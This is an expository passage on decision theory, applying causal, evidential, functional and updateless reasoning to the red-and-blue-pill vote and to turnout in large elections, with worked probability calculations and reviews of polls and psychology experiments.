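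Pirate Wires' *which button would you press* reports Urban's clarification that even toddlers must choose, alone in a room and without help. If a tenth of the world's population pressed at random, about 400 million people would press blue without understanding the danger. Everyone choosing red is therefore unrealistic, and a blue majority is the only likely way for everyone to survive. This answers the common objection that there is nobody to save because people are in danger only if they choose blue.

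This is a good reason to hope that blue wins, and to campaign for it if there were time, but it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to press blue. If everyone who understood the question pressed red, the blue share would be about 5% and one more blue vote would save nobody. The toddlers matter to a single voter's choice mainly because others may press blue to protect them, which could bring the vote closer to a tie. They also affect *v*, because a voter who cares little about people who knowingly took the risk may care a great deal about children who didn't, and a pivotal vote would save both.

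Advocates of red also mention the family a blue voter might leave behind. Their grief is a real harm, but the strangers she might save have families too. If she counts grief on both sides, it changes *v* only to the extent that her death would hurt others more or less than a typical stranger's would.

Morality may not require anyone to act as though *v* were 1. Kreuder compares the vote to Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who can save a drowning child by ruining a pair of shoes. Most people think that she must save the child, but a blue voter risks her life. On this view, pressing blue is admirable but not a duty. Kreuder also describes a dispute about character. One side thinks that pressing red is callous or cynical, and the other thinks that pressing blue is foolhardy. Which side is right also depends partly on the expected vote. Pressing blue in a close vote is dangerous but could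 save lives, whereas a voter who has good reason to expect a blue share of 30% would probably die without saving anyone.

### Raising the threshold

Blue could need more or less than half of the votes. If it needs a share greater than *t*, a pivotal blue vote saves about *t* × *n* people, and a voter should choose blue if

*v* × *t* × *f*(*t*) > P(the blue share is below *t*).

Suppose her belief is a bell curve centered on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If blue needs more than half the votes, she should choose it if *v* is above about 0.13. If blue needs more than 80%, it will probably lose, so she should choose it only if *v* is above about 2.3.

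A higher threshold doesn't always make blue harder to justify. Someone who thinks every blue share equally likely should choose blue if *v* is above 1, whatever the threshold. With the Beta(1/2, 1/2) belief, raising the threshold from 50% to 80% lowers the required *v* from 1.57 to about 1.11. Blue is more likely to lose at the higher threshold. But this voter thinks a share near 80% is more likely than one near 50%, and a pivotal vote would save 80% of the others instead of 50%.

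The blogger Aella ran the 80% version as a poll on X, and 66.5% chose blue, so in a real vote all the blue voters would have died. The blue share was higher than in Urban's poll, even though blue needed far more votes to win. This is another reason to doubt that respondents chose as they would if the danger were real. The comparison doesn't prove that people ignore the threshold, because the two polls reached different audiences.

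### Pills, buttons and blenders

In a popular rewording, everyone stands outside a room-sized blender that will kill whoever steps in, unless more than half of them do and it jams. Stepping in has the same consequences as taking the blue pill, but some people who would readily press a blue button say they would never enter the blender. Pirate Wires suggests a milder version in which nothing happens to people who press red.

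Other wordings make blue more attractive. Suppose a kidnapper lets his captives vote on whether to release everyone or kill some of them. If killing wins, he kills the people who voted for release. Voting for release is the blue choice, and it sounds like the only decent one.

Under the pivotal-vote rule, a voter's choice depends on how she expects others to vote, and they may respond to the wording even if she would rather not. The right choice can therefore differ between two versions even if the same combination of choices leads to the same deaths in both. Those who choose red in every version disagree, and argue that someone who presses blue but avoids the blender has let a label or a gruesome image decide for her. This would be a good argument if she expected the same votes in both cases.

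Suppose she expects about 0.58 of people to press the blue button but only about 0.2 to enter the blender, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each case. She should press blue if *v* is above about 0.15, but enter the blender only if *v* is above about 45. Someone who values every life equally can therefore consistently press blue and stay out of the blender. It would be inconsistent to give different answers while expecting the same votes and caring equally about the people at risk.

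YouGov tested a small change in wording by giving the other half of its sample yellow and purple buttons instead of blue and red. Yellow, which had the same effect as blue, got 62% of the vote, compared with 64% for blue. Party loyalty might have influenced the answers, since blue is the Democratic colour in the United States and red the Republican one. Among Republicans, 49% chose blue and 63% chose yellow, while Democrats barely changed. But independents were 14 points less likely to choose yellow than blue, and each of these groups had only about 150 to 200 people for each question, so some of these differences may be chance. The blender version seems so different because it describes the danger differently, and YouGov's test did not vary that description.

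Wording can matter even to people who understand that the versions are equivalent. Suppose that two friends face the vote alone, so that blue wins only if both choose it, and that each values the other's life as much as her own. Each should then choose the pill she thinks the other is more likely to choose. They can't work out which pill that is from the payoffs, so they have to look for something that makes one option stand out to both of them. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such focal points, like the station clock where two people who have lost each other might both think to wait. A blender is a strong hint to stay out, and if each friend expects the other to take the hint, both stay out and live.

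## The red and blue pill vote when voters' choices are correlated

Suppose everyone in the pill vote runs the same program on the same inputs. They will all choose the same pill, and everyone will live whichever it is. Voters who follow EDT or FDT are therefore indifferent between the pills. Selfish voters who follow CDT choose red, because red weakly dominates blue for them, and they all live too. In the prisoner's dilemma, copies that cooperate do better than copies that follow CDT, but they have no such advantage in this vote.

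A few uncorrelated votes can change this. Suppose that a tenth of eight billion voters are toddlers who choose at random, and that the rest are adults who all reason exactly alike. About 400 million toddlers take the blue pill. They die if the adults choose red, but everyone lives if the adults choose blue, because the blue share is then 95%. EDT and FDT both recommend blue to any adult who cares about the toddlers at all, since choosing it saves them at no risk to her.

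Mistakes have a similar effect, even among selfish copies. Suppose there are three copies, and each takes the wrong pill 1% of the time, independently of the others. If they all aim for red, a copy dies if she takes blue by mistake and neither of the others does. The probability of this is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 1 in 100. If they all aim for blue, she dies only if she takes blue as intended and both of the others take red by mistake, and the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000. EDT and FDT therefore recommend aiming for blue. CDT recommends aiming for red, since that protects her against the others' mistakes and CDT treats her aim as having no effect on theirs. An independent selfish voter has the same reason to choose red. A copy who treats the others' aims as changing with her own can also protect herself against her own mistakes by aiming for blue, because a blue majority would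 save her in cases where she would otherwise have aimed for red and taken blue by mistake.

Most human voters are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. To advise a voter, we need to know either how much she can infer about the others' choices from her own, or how many votes depend on the reasoning behind her choice. These two questions lead to different calculations.

### One's own vote as a sample of one

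*'Rationality' of voting in elections* describes an evidential voter who treats her decision to vote as evidence that more people like her will vote. Similarly, choosing blue in the pill vote is evidence about how many others choose blue.

Suppose her belief about the blue share *x* follows the U-shaped Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. If she regards herself as a typical voter, her own choice is one more observation. Choosing blue changes the distribution to Beta(3/2, 1/2), which multiplies the density at each *x* by 2*x*. Choosing red changes it to Beta(1/2, 3/2), which multiplies the density by 2(1 − *x*). For example, a blue share of 0.9 becomes 1.8 times as likely as before if she chooses blue, and a fifth as likely if she chooses red.

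| | If she chooses blue | If she chooses red |
|---|---|---|
| Expected blue share among the others | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Chance of a red majority | 1/2 − 1/π = 0.182 | 1/2 + 1/π = 0.818 |
| Average blue share when red wins | 0.312 | 0.153 |
| Expected share of the others who die | 0.057 | 0.125 |
| Expected share of the others who live | 0.943 | 0.875 |

The third row counts against blue. If she chooses blue and red wins anyway, more of the others have probably chosen blue too, so more people die. But a red majority is so much less likely if she chooses blue that the expected number of deaths still falls by more than half.

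With *n* other voters, choosing blue is associated with about 0.068 × *n* more survivors among them, and it brings a 0.182 chance of her own death. If she values each of their lives at *v* times her own, she should choose blue if

*v* × 0.068 × *n* > 0.182,

which means that *n* must be greater than about 2.7/*v*. Someone who would die to save a hundred strangers but no fewer has *v* = 0.01, so she should choose blue once there are about 270 others. In a vote of eight billion, *v* needs to be only about one three-billionth. The independent voter in the previous section needed a *v* above 1.57 with the same belief, however many people voted.

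Almost none of this difference comes from the effect of her vote. With a thousand other voters, she expects 943 of them to live if she chooses blue and 875 if she chooses red. The chance that her vote decides the outcome accounts for only about a third of one of those 68 extra expected survivors. The rest of the difference arises because choosing blue is evidence that she belongs to an electorate in which more people survive.

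She may doubt that she is typical and count her choice as less than a full observation. If she gives it a hundredth of the weight, adding 0.01 instead of 1 to one of the curve's parameters, the extra survivors fall to about 0.0008 × *n* and the required number of voters rises to about 600/*v*, still a tiny fraction of the world's population. If her belief is symmetric about one half, then however weak the correlation, blue is the better choice when the electorate is large enough.

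EDT's advice can reverse if the voter expects blue to lose. Suppose her belief about the blue share is a bell curve centered on 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Choosing blue then raises her expectation of the blue share by about 0.012 compared with choosing red, but red is almost certain to win either way. In a vote of eight billion, choosing blue therefore raises the number of deaths she expects by about 95 million, so EDT recommends red even if she cares far more about strangers than about herself.

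### Choosing for a block of voters

A functional voter asks whose votes depend on the output of her reasoning. In Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else*, a voter imagines a cohort of people who think as she does and asks whether the benefit of them all acting in a certain way outweighs the drawbacks. Members of the cohort don't have to be exact copies of her. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the functional chooser reasons the same way about an agent who runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm.

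Let *C* be the share of the electorate made up of a voter and the group whose votes will match hers because they decide as she does, and let *B* be the share who will choose blue regardless. Everyone else chooses red. If *B* is already above one half, her group's choice makes no difference. If *B* is below one half but *B* + *C* is above it, choosing blue saves the share *B*. If *B* + *C* is below one half, blue loses whatever her group does, and choosing it kills the share *C*, including her.

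Suppose again that toddlers give blue 5% of the vote, but that only 30% of the electorate belongs to her block, the people who reason as she does, and the remaining adults will choose red. If her block chooses red, 400 million people die. If it chooses blue, blue gets only 35% of the vote and 2.8 billion die. Blue led to fewer deaths in the earlier case because all the other adults belonged to her block.

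If *C* is above one half, the block is a majority by itself, so blue wins whenever the block chooses it. Choosing blue then saves anyone outside the block who also chose blue, and harms nobody. But the number of people saved shrinks as the block grows, and reaches zero when the block includes every voter, as in the vote among exact copies.

For smaller blocks, she needs a belief about the uncorrelated voters. Suppose the proportion of them who choose blue follows a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. The table gives the expected share of the whole electorate that a blue choice would save or kill. It leaves out any extra weight she gives her own life, which hardly matters in a vote of billions unless *v* is extremely small or the two expectations are almost equal.

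| Block *C* | Chance that blue loses despite the block | Expected share saved by blue | Expected share killed by blue | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.497 | 0.003 | 0.005 | red |
| 0.1 | 0.465 | 0.032 | 0.046 | red |
| 0.2 | 0.420 | 0.064 | 0.084 | red |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 | equal |
| 0.4 | 0.268 | 0.139 | 0.107 | blue |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | blue |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | blue |

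The curve's height at one half is 2/π, so a very small block changes the result with a probability of about *C* × 2/π. Changing the result saves half the electorate, so the expected saving from voting blue is about 0.318 × *C*. But blue loses about half the time, and the block's members then die, so the expected loss is about 0.5 × *C*. Red is better because this loss is larger than the saving.

To find where the advice switches, let *q* be the chance that blue loses even with the block's votes. The block changes the result if the blue proportion among the uncorrelated voters falls in a certain range around one half, which has a probability of 1 − 2*q*. On average, half of those voters, or (1 − *C*)/2 of the electorate, are then saved. Blue is better if

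(1 − 2*q*) × (1 − *C*)/2 > *C* × *q*,

which simplifies to *q* < (1 − *C*)/2. This rule holds for any belief that is symmetric about one half. A block of one third loses only if fewer than a quarter of the uncorrelated voters choose blue. The Beta(1/2, 1/2) curve gives that a probability of exactly 1/3, and (1 − 1/3)/2 is also 1/3, so the switch comes at *C* = 1/3.

Even a tiny block can change what a voter should do, because most of the lives she risks are other people's. Suppose she thinks any blue share from 0.25 to 0.75 is equally likely. Alone, she should choose blue only if *v* is above 0.5. If she decides for a block of a thousand, choosing blue saves about a thousand lives in expectation and loses about five hundred. Her own life is only one of the thousand at risk, so she should choose blue if *v* is above about 0.001. A small block should decide roughly as a single voter with *v*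 = 1 would, even if its members are much more selfish than that. Whether this favors blue depends on her beliefs about the blue share. With the Beta(1/2, 1/2) belief, a voter with *v* = 1 should choose red, and so should a small block.

This analysis counts the lives of block members and other blue voters equally. A voter might instead care more about toddlers than about people who knowingly took the risk. With the Beta(1/2, 1/2) belief, a small block should choose blue if its members value each life they might save at more than about 1.57 times their own.

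### Why evidence and control can favour different pills

A voter might believe that the blue share follows a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution and that 1% of eight billion people decide as she does. If she treats her vote as a typical sample, choosing blue is associated with about 550 million fewer deaths. If she counts only the votes that depend on her reasoning, she should expect choosing blue to save about 25 million people and kill about 40 million. The first calculation favors blue and the second favors red, although both start from the same belief about the blue share.

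The reason is that her choice is evidence about which electorate she is in, but it controls only some of the votes within that electorate. Suppose two electorates are equally likely, one with a blue share of 0.1 and the other with 0.9. Learning that she chooses blue makes the second nine times as likely as the first, and nobody dies in the second. But if she is in the first, a block of 1% cannot give blue a majority, and its members would die if they voted blue. A U-shaped belief puts most of the probability on such lopsided results, so choosing blue is very good news but her control over the block is almost useless.

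The next table compares the two calculations for other beliefs. The belief is about everyone else's vote in the sample-of-one calculation, and about the voters who do not decide as she does in the block calculation. The bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Belief about the blue share | Own vote as a sample of one | Smallest block that should choose blue |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | blue | one third |
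| Any share from 0.25 to 0.75 equally likely | blue | almost any size |
| Bell curve around 0.6 | blue | almost any size |
| Bell curve around 0.4 | red | about 0.10 |
| Bell curve around 0.3 | red | about 0.29 |

The disagreement can also go in the opposite direction. If the blue share follows a bell curve centered on 0.4, blue will probably lose, so a single blue vote is bad news. But the loss will be narrow, and a block containing a fifth of the voters would have about a 69% chance of overturning it.

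EDT and FDT can each support either calculation, depending on how the votes are correlated. An evidential voter who knew that exactly a fifth of the electorate would match her choice, and that her choice told her nothing about the rest, would do the block calculation and get the same answer as a functional voter. The theories differ, as they did for Alice and Sue, when her vote is also evidence about people who do not share her reasoning. For example, her vote may be evidence of how trustingly most people were raised, which EDT would take into account and FDT would ignore. A functional voter can accept the sample-of-one calculation only if what makes the blue share high or low is a way of reasoning that she shares with the whole electorate.

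A contributor to *To blue or not to blue?*, a thread on a philosophy forum, rejects the evidential calculation on causal grounds. A voter who surprises herself by choosing red may become much more pessimistic about everyone else, but choosing a pill to avoid that pessimism would be "optimizing for good news", which the contributor considers the one-boxer's mistake in Newcomb's problem. In a vote of eight billion, even if everyone is exactly as likely to choose blue as red, her choice can change the actual chance that blue loses by only about 1 in 110,000. A functional theorist also thinks that the evidential voter is mostly seeking good news about strangers, and disagrees with the causal theorist only about the people in her own block.

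The same contributor also considers a campaign to promote blue before the vote. Its expected value is the chance that it turns a red majority into a blue one, multiplied by the number of people who were going to choose blue anyway, minus the chance that it fails to do so, multiplied by the number of converts, who would then die. This has the same form as the block calculation, with the converts in place of *C*. A causal theorist can therefore accept the arithmetic and recommend blue to a campaigner who could win over enough people. But she denies that an individual voter is in the campaigner's position towards people who happen to think as the voter does.

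### Are human voters alike enough?

One objection to treating votes as correlated is that people are too different. Some answer by instinct, some look for a dominant option, and some change their minds when the pills are replaced with blenders. Agarwal (2026) points out in *Red Button, Blue Button* that the argument for red as the dominant choice assumes that votes are independent, and that the important question is which decision rules the population uses. Candidates include an urge to protect the vulnerable, a wish to stay alive for one's family, contrarianism and FDT itself.

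This objection does little damage to the evidential calculation, which works with very weak correlations, but it is a serious problem for a block of one third. A voter's block contains only people who would reconsider when she does and reach the same conclusion, and very few people would decide by comparing 0.318 with 0.5. Many more may share her simple reason for choosing blue. Millions of people may think that some voters are bound to take blue and need protecting, but most of them act on that thought without working out whether their block is big enough. They are not in her block, because they would not switch with her if she worked it out and switched to red.

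A reflective voter probably has to use the rule for a small block, and her choice then depends on what she expects everyone else to do. She should still choose blue if she holds the flat belief from 0.25 to 0.75, but red if she holds Beta(1/2, 1/2).

Even slight evidence from a voter's own choice can matter when the vote is likely to be close. This limits another objection, that a voter who has seen polls with tens of thousands of answers can learn next to nothing from her own. Suppose she treats earlier choices as a fair sample and has seen two thousand of them, split evenly. Her own choice then moves her expectation of the blue share by only 1 part in 2,001, but a result near one half is so likely that blue is still the better choice for her if *n* is above about 58/*v*. The split in the polls matters more than their size. If 1,200 of the two thousand had chosen red, she would be almost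 certain of a red majority, and choosing blue would be associated with about four million more deaths among eight billion people. If 1,200 had chosen blue, she would expect everyone to live whichever pill she took.

Nobody who answered the real polls was in danger, so the voter's own choice is her only observation of how people vote when they could die. It may therefore be stronger evidence than a single poll answer, but one frightened person's choice is still weak evidence about eight billion others.

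Some advocates of red also appeal to the correlation. They argue that a voter who is drawn to red has already learned that people who think as she does tend to choose red, so she should expect many red votes even if she ends up choosing blue. This is a fair use of the evidence, and it may move her belief from around 0.5 to around 0.4, where a single blue vote is bad news. But she knows her leaning whichever pill she takes, so she should include it in her belief before she compares the pills. Her final choice can still give her further evidence, unless her leaning already predicts it perfectly, as in the tickle defence. An evidential voter should count only this further evidence when she compares the pills.

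The simplest argument for red is that it requires no trust. Anyone who takes the red pill lives regardless of what others choose, so if everyone takes it, everyone lives. Agarwal replies that red saves everyone only if nobody chooses blue, whereas a blue majority saves everyone even if nearly half the voters choose red. People who all understood this, and knew that the others did too, could choose blue with confidence.

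However, Agarwal notes that the most people die when the vote is almost evenly split, and that someone who wants everyone to live should vote with the majority. A block that chooses blue but is too small to produce a majority can therefore bring the result close to the worst possible. Suppose that 15% of 8 billion voters take blue regardless, the block is 30%, and the rest take red. If the block chooses red, 1.2 billion people die, compared with 3.6 billion if it chooses blue. The additional deaths are all members of the block, who would have lived if the block had chosen red. So the objection about trust is strongest for blocks large enough to add greatly to the deaths but too small to be confident of winning, and it doesn't apply to a block that is a majority by itself.

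### Forecasts and the choice of a prior

UDT can differ from CDT and EDT when voters hear a forecast before they choose. Suppose 40% of eight billion people will take blue regardless, 40% will take red regardless, and the remaining 20% all reason alike. Before the vote, a forecaster who is never wrong announces the final blue share, taking into account how people will respond to the announcement.

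If the block chooses red on hearing "40%" and blue on hearing "60%", either announcement would come true. Suppose the forecaster announces 40%. A member of the block who updates on this is certain that blue will lose, so she takes red under both CDT and EDT, and 3.2 billion people die. An updateless voter compares policies as if she had not yet heard the announcement. If the block's policy is to take blue whatever it hears, an announcement of 40% would be wrong, so the forecaster has to say 60%, and everyone lives.

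The policy can lead to more deaths if the block is wrong about the other voters. If only 20% of people take blue regardless, a block that always takes blue raises the blue share to 40%, and 3.2 billion people die instead of 1.6 billion. If the 20% and 40% cases are the only possibilities and the block must choose between always taking blue and always taking red, blue is better when the 40% case had a probability above one third before the announcement. An updateless voter still follows that comparison after hearing "40%", even though she knows that she will die if she takes blue. Her choice is the pill vote's counterpart to leaving $1,000 on the table in front of a full box, except that she gives up her life instead of $1,000.

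UDT does not specify which probabilities the voter should start from. Two common ways to represent complete ignorance of the blue share are the flat curve, on which every share is equally likely, and Beta(1/2, 1/2). If the voter treats her own choice as a sample of one, the two give almost the same threshold. Blue is better if *n* is above 3/*v* with the flat curve, or above 2.7/*v* with Beta(1/2, 1/2). But for a block of 20%, blue is better with the flat curve and red is better with Beta(1/2, 1/2). UDT also does not specify how much of her knowledge the voter should set aside. She could set aside the polls and keep what she knows about human nature, or set aside both, along with the fact that she is inclined to choose red.

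The problem is harder if the size of her block depends on which answers various reasoning procedures produce, because those answers are mathematical facts she has not worked out. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses whether an updateless agent should keep caring about possibilities that turn out to be logically impossible, in proportion to how probable they seemed at the start. Its tentative answer is that the agent's designer would have to supply a "logical prior", a set of starting probabilities for mathematical statements. A human voter has no such designer. If she works out while deliberating that hardly anyone else's reasoning leads to blue, she needs to know whether to act on that discovery or on what seemed likely beforehand.

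## Whether to vote in a large election

Blue voters in the pill vote die if their side loses, while someone who votes for the losing candidate in an ordinary election loses only the time she spent voting. One vote almost never decides a large election, so voting doesn't seem worth even that time, yet millions of people vote.

Suppose about 100,000 people will vote in an election, and Ruth prefers the challenger. A victory for the challenger is worth $1,000 to her, while reading about the candidates and driving to the polling place would take $20 worth of her time. Her belief about the incumbent's lead among everyone else is a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 2,000 votes. The incumbent stays in office if there is a tie, so Ruth's vote changes the result only if everyone else splits exactly evenly. The chance of that is about 1 in 5,000, so her vote is worth about 20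 cents to her, and under CDT she should stay at home.

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argued in 2007, in work that Neal summarises, that the puzzle disappears if voters care about one another. Suppose Ruth thinks the challenger's victory would be worth $1,000 to each of the 100,000 voters, and she values a dollar for a stranger as much as a cent for herself. The victory is then worth about $1 million to her, and a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing it is worth $200, ten times the cost of voting. As in the pill vote, a larger electorate would not change this, because a tie would be less likely but proportionately more people would benefit.

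People may also vote because they enjoy it or want to seem responsible. Neal sets all these motives aside and assumes that voters care only about how the result affects them personally. Any remaining reason to vote must then come from the connection between their choices and other people's.

### Turning out as good news

Arif Ahmed has considered the possibility that selfish voters follow EDT. Ruth's voting is evidence that other people who share her politics will vote too, and their votes would help the challenger. With her stakes, EDT recommends voting if the challenger's chance of winning is more than two percentage points higher given that she votes than given that she stays at home.

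Neal illustrates the argument with a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote yes. Opponents don't need to vote, because staying at home has the same effect as voting no. For simplicity, suppose everyone eligible favours the policy and only turnout is uncertain. If Ruth thinks every turnout from 0% to 100% is equally likely and regards herself as typical, the referendum has a 75% chance of passing given that she votes and a 25% chance given that she doesn't. If a victory is worth $1,000 to her, voting is good news worth $500.

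Yudkowsky argues in *'Rationality' of voting in elections* that, under EDT, Ruth's vote is much weaker good news than this. By election day, she has seen turnout figures from earlier elections, and perhaps a friend has told her that he voted. Her own choice then adds little evidence, as it would if she had glimpsed the contents of Newcomb's opaque box. If she had watched about 1,600 people like herself decide whether to vote, and half had voted, her own vote would raise the chance of success by only two percentage points, just enough to cover the cost of voting.

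Public records contain millions of decisions, but they come from other elections. Suppose that, given these records, Ruth's estimate of this turnout follows a bell curve centered on one half, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Voting then still raises the chance of success by about 3.2 points, which is worth $32. With a standard deviation of one point, it is worth only $16, and under EDT she should stay at home. An evidential voter may therefore have a reason to vote despite the records, but only if the contest is close and the turnout is hard to predict.

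*Grafstein*, an entry in Wikisum's archive of graduate students' notes, describes an evidential argument of this kind that the political scientist Robert Grafstein made in 1991. He compares the voter to someone who wants to intercept a colleague on his way to work. If their tastes are nearly identical, she can ask herself which route she would take from his house and wait for him along it. Similarly, a voter can learn from her own turnout whether her political group will turn out.

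An objection in the notes is that the colleague would not change his route if she chose one she disliked. This is the tickle defence again. If Ruth would rather stay at home, she already has the bad news about people like her, and forcing herself to vote doesn't improve it. Grafstein concedes that an agent can act out of character and break the statistical link, but replies that this can't be her expected, rational behavior. His reply doesn't help a voter who is inclined to stay at home and wants a reason to vote. She needs some connection between her final decision and other people's, such as Ahmed's shared way of deliberating.

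Neal accepts that EDT recommends voting in the referendum, but thinks a selfish person should stay home, for the same reason Alice should defect against Sue.

### Deciding for a cohort

Yudkowsky's own argument for voting is that Ruth determines the output of a procedure that other voters also run, so she should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of the whole cohort voting. In his example, one candidate beats another by 50,833 votes to 50,220. No single vote changed the winner, but 614 more votes for the loser would have.

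Suppose that each member of Ruth's cohort supports the challenger, has $1,000 at stake, and pays $20 to vote. If the cohort has *k* members, their votes change the result when the incumbent's lead among everyone else is between 0 and *k* − 1.

| Voters in the cohort | Chance that they change the result | Expected benefit to each | Net gain to each after paying $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | $0.20 | −$19.80 |
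| 100 | 0.02 | $20 | about zero |
| 600 | 0.118 | $118 | $98 |
| 2,000 | 0.341 | $341 | $321 |

A cohort of 600 spends $12,000 on voting and can expect about $71,000 in return. A cohort breaks even at about 100 members, or one voter in a thousand. In the pill vote, a block sometimes had to make up a third of the electorate before it should choose blue, because its members died if they fell short, whereas members of a cohort that falls short in an election lose $20 each.

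The required cohort size grows quickly as the expected margin widens. If Ruth expects the incumbent to lead by 10,000 votes, with the same standard deviation, the cohort breaks even only at about 5,900 members. Yudkowsky accepts that voting can be irrational when nobody expects a close result, when the candidates hardly differ, or when too few people vote for reasons like one's own.

The members of a very large cohort should not all vote either. Suppose the contest is close again and the cohort has 10,000 members. If they all vote, the challenger is practically certain to win, but many of the votes are unnecessary. Their best shared policy is for each to vote with probability of about 0.61, using a random device as in Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma. Compared with everyone voting, this costs each member about $1.20 through a lower chance of victory and saves about $7.90 in time.

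As with the campaign for blue, a causal theorist could use the table to advise an organiser who can bring 600 people to the polls, but would tell each of the 600 to stay at home. Yudkowsky finds it strange that, on this view, nobody's vote makes a difference in an election decided by three votes. The causal theorist can reply that the votes together produced the result although no single vote was necessary, and that Ruth is choosing only her own vote.

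The harder problem for the logical argument is to say who belongs to the cohort. Yudkowsky leaves several possibilities open. Ruth's decision to vote at all may be linked to a large group of people, and her choice of candidate to a smaller one. The members' costs and benefits may differ, in which case they may share one step in their reasoning but not a final answer. If only people who have heard of LDT count, the cohort may be too small for voting to be worthwhile. Yudkowsky's alternative is that learning about LDT merely removes an obstacle, so Ruth can keep voting for the same ordinary reasons as millions of others. This would give her a large cohort, but only if she decides for those reasons. If she would stay at home whenever the table showed a loss, she is using a procedure that most of them have never considered.

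### Whether people reason this way

*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) tested whether people treat their own votes as a means of getting others to vote. It gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about what decides an election. In the set-up described by Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, the students imagined that they supported Party A in a fictional state with 4 million supporters of each of two parties and 4 million independents. One group read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. The other group read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its own supporters to the polls would win.

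A single vote for Party A has the same effect under both theories, but a supporter's decision to vote is a sign of victory only under the second, in which the turnout of people like her decides the election. Students who had read the second theory were more likely to say they would vote and to think that their decision would affect other supporters. A sense of duty or the effort of voting can't easily explain the difference, since both were the same for the two groups. However, the students were answering a questionnaire about an imaginary state, and they may behave differently when voting takes an hour of their own time.

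In another experiment, Quattrone and Tversky had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. Some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others that they tolerate it worse. The students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told went with a long life, even though keeping an arm in cold water longer does not make the heart healthier.

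Neither experiment can show that these people chose correctly. Quattrone and Tversky describe a "voter's illusion", and all the decision theories agree that anyone who believes her vote makes strangers vote is under an illusion. But a student who only thought that her vote would be good news made no factual mistake. Causal and evidential theorists dispute whether she should act on that news, and counting how many students did so cannot settle the dispute. The cold-water result also gives little support to logical decision theorists. Life expectancy in that experiment is like the parasite in the cat example, so the extra discomfort is pointless under FDT as well as CDT. If people act to produce good signs even in such cases, their willingness to vote is poor evidence that they have noticed a shared procedure.

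*Evidential Equilibria* (2015), an economics paper, explains turnout by suggesting that voters reason evidentially and abstainers reason causally. It classes evidential reasoning as a rule of thumb and tries to prove it invalid with the example of a Calvinist, who believes that God decided at the beginning of time whom to save. Good works are tiresome and can't change God's decision, though they may be a sign of having been chosen. Idleness is better for the Calvinist if he is saved and better if he is not, so, by elementary logic, idleness is better. By the same logic, a student who would enjoy the cinema more than studying, whether she passes or fails, should go to the cinema even when studying would help her pass. We can reject this conclusion and keep the one about the Calvinist only by adding the premise that nothing matters except causal influence on the circumstances, which evidential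 theorists deny.

The paper also argues that civic duty can't explain why more people vote when they expect a close result. That is a fair objection to the duty explanation, but the altruistic calculation predicts the same pattern, because a tie is more likely in a close election.

Other research shows that voters project their preferences onto the electorate. *Evidential Equilibria* reproduces survey figures for US presidential elections from 1952 to 1988. In 1960, 78.4% of Kennedy's voters expected him to win, and 84.2% of Nixon's voters expected Nixon to win. Overwhelming evidence can overcome this tendency, as in 1984, when only 28.8% of Mondale's voters expected him to beat Reagan. *If They Were to Vote, They Would Vote for Us*, by Koudenburg and colleagues, reports two field studies in which voters expected their party to get a larger share of the vote if non-voters also voted. Voters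 overestimated their party's support even after seeing forecasts based on polls, and the most committed voters overestimated it the most.

These findings bear only indirectly on turnout, because they concern what people infer from preferring a party, whereas Ahmed's voter infers something from her decision to vote. Wishful thinking, or having friends who mostly share one's preference, could produce the same figures. And someone who overestimates her party's support even after seeing opinion polls is not following EDT, under which her own preference should count for less as other evidence accumulates.

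People may also act as if they could influence a result without believing they can. Shafir and Tversky call this quasi-magical thinking in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). They found that many players in a prisoner's dilemma defect when they know the other player's choice, whichever it is, but cooperate when they don't. An evidential player could do the same deliberately, even though she would defect on learning either choice, because her choice is evidence about the other's only while she doesn't know what the other chose.

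### The tolerant and conscientious voter

In the cases so far, EDT recommends what many people already think a good citizen should do. Neal suspects that this makes its reasoning look better than it is, and describes an election in which EDT recommends something else. Tolerant people tend to support the liberal candidate and conscientious people the conservative. Ruth is both, but tolerance has shaped her politics more, so she supports the liberal. Conscientious people also decide whether to vote in a different way from others, who are more impulsive. Her decision is therefore evidence about the turnout of conscientious people, most of whom support the conservative, but not about anyone else's turnout.

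Suppose the liberal is the challenger from the earlier example and there are 50,000 conscientious people, 70% of them conservative. Each extra percentage point of turnout in this group adds 350 votes for the conservative and 150 for the liberal. Ruth expects about half the group to vote, with a standard deviation of five points. If she treats herself as a typical member, she should expect the group's turnout to be one point higher given that she votes than given that she doesn't. That extra point gives the conservative a net gain of 200 votes and lowers the liberal's chance of winning by about four percentage points.

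Under EDT, her vote is therefore bad news worth $40, in addition to the $20 it costs her. She should stay at home even if voting were free, or if abstaining carried a $50 fine. Under CDT she should also stay at home, but only because $20 is more than 20 cents. If voting were free, or abstaining carried a $50 fine, she should vote for the candidate she prefers. Neal finds the evidential reasoning bizarre.

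An evidential theorist can question whether Ruth's choice is such evidence. If she stays at home because most conscientious people oppose her candidate, she has a reason that conscientious conservatives lack. By the same calculation they should vote, since high turnout among conscientious people is good news for them. Her staying at home for this reason is therefore little evidence that they will too, and without that evidence EDT gives her no reason not to vote. This defence works only if Ruth knows why she is choosing as she does. If she can observe only that people with her temperament tend to act alike, her voting is still bad news for her.

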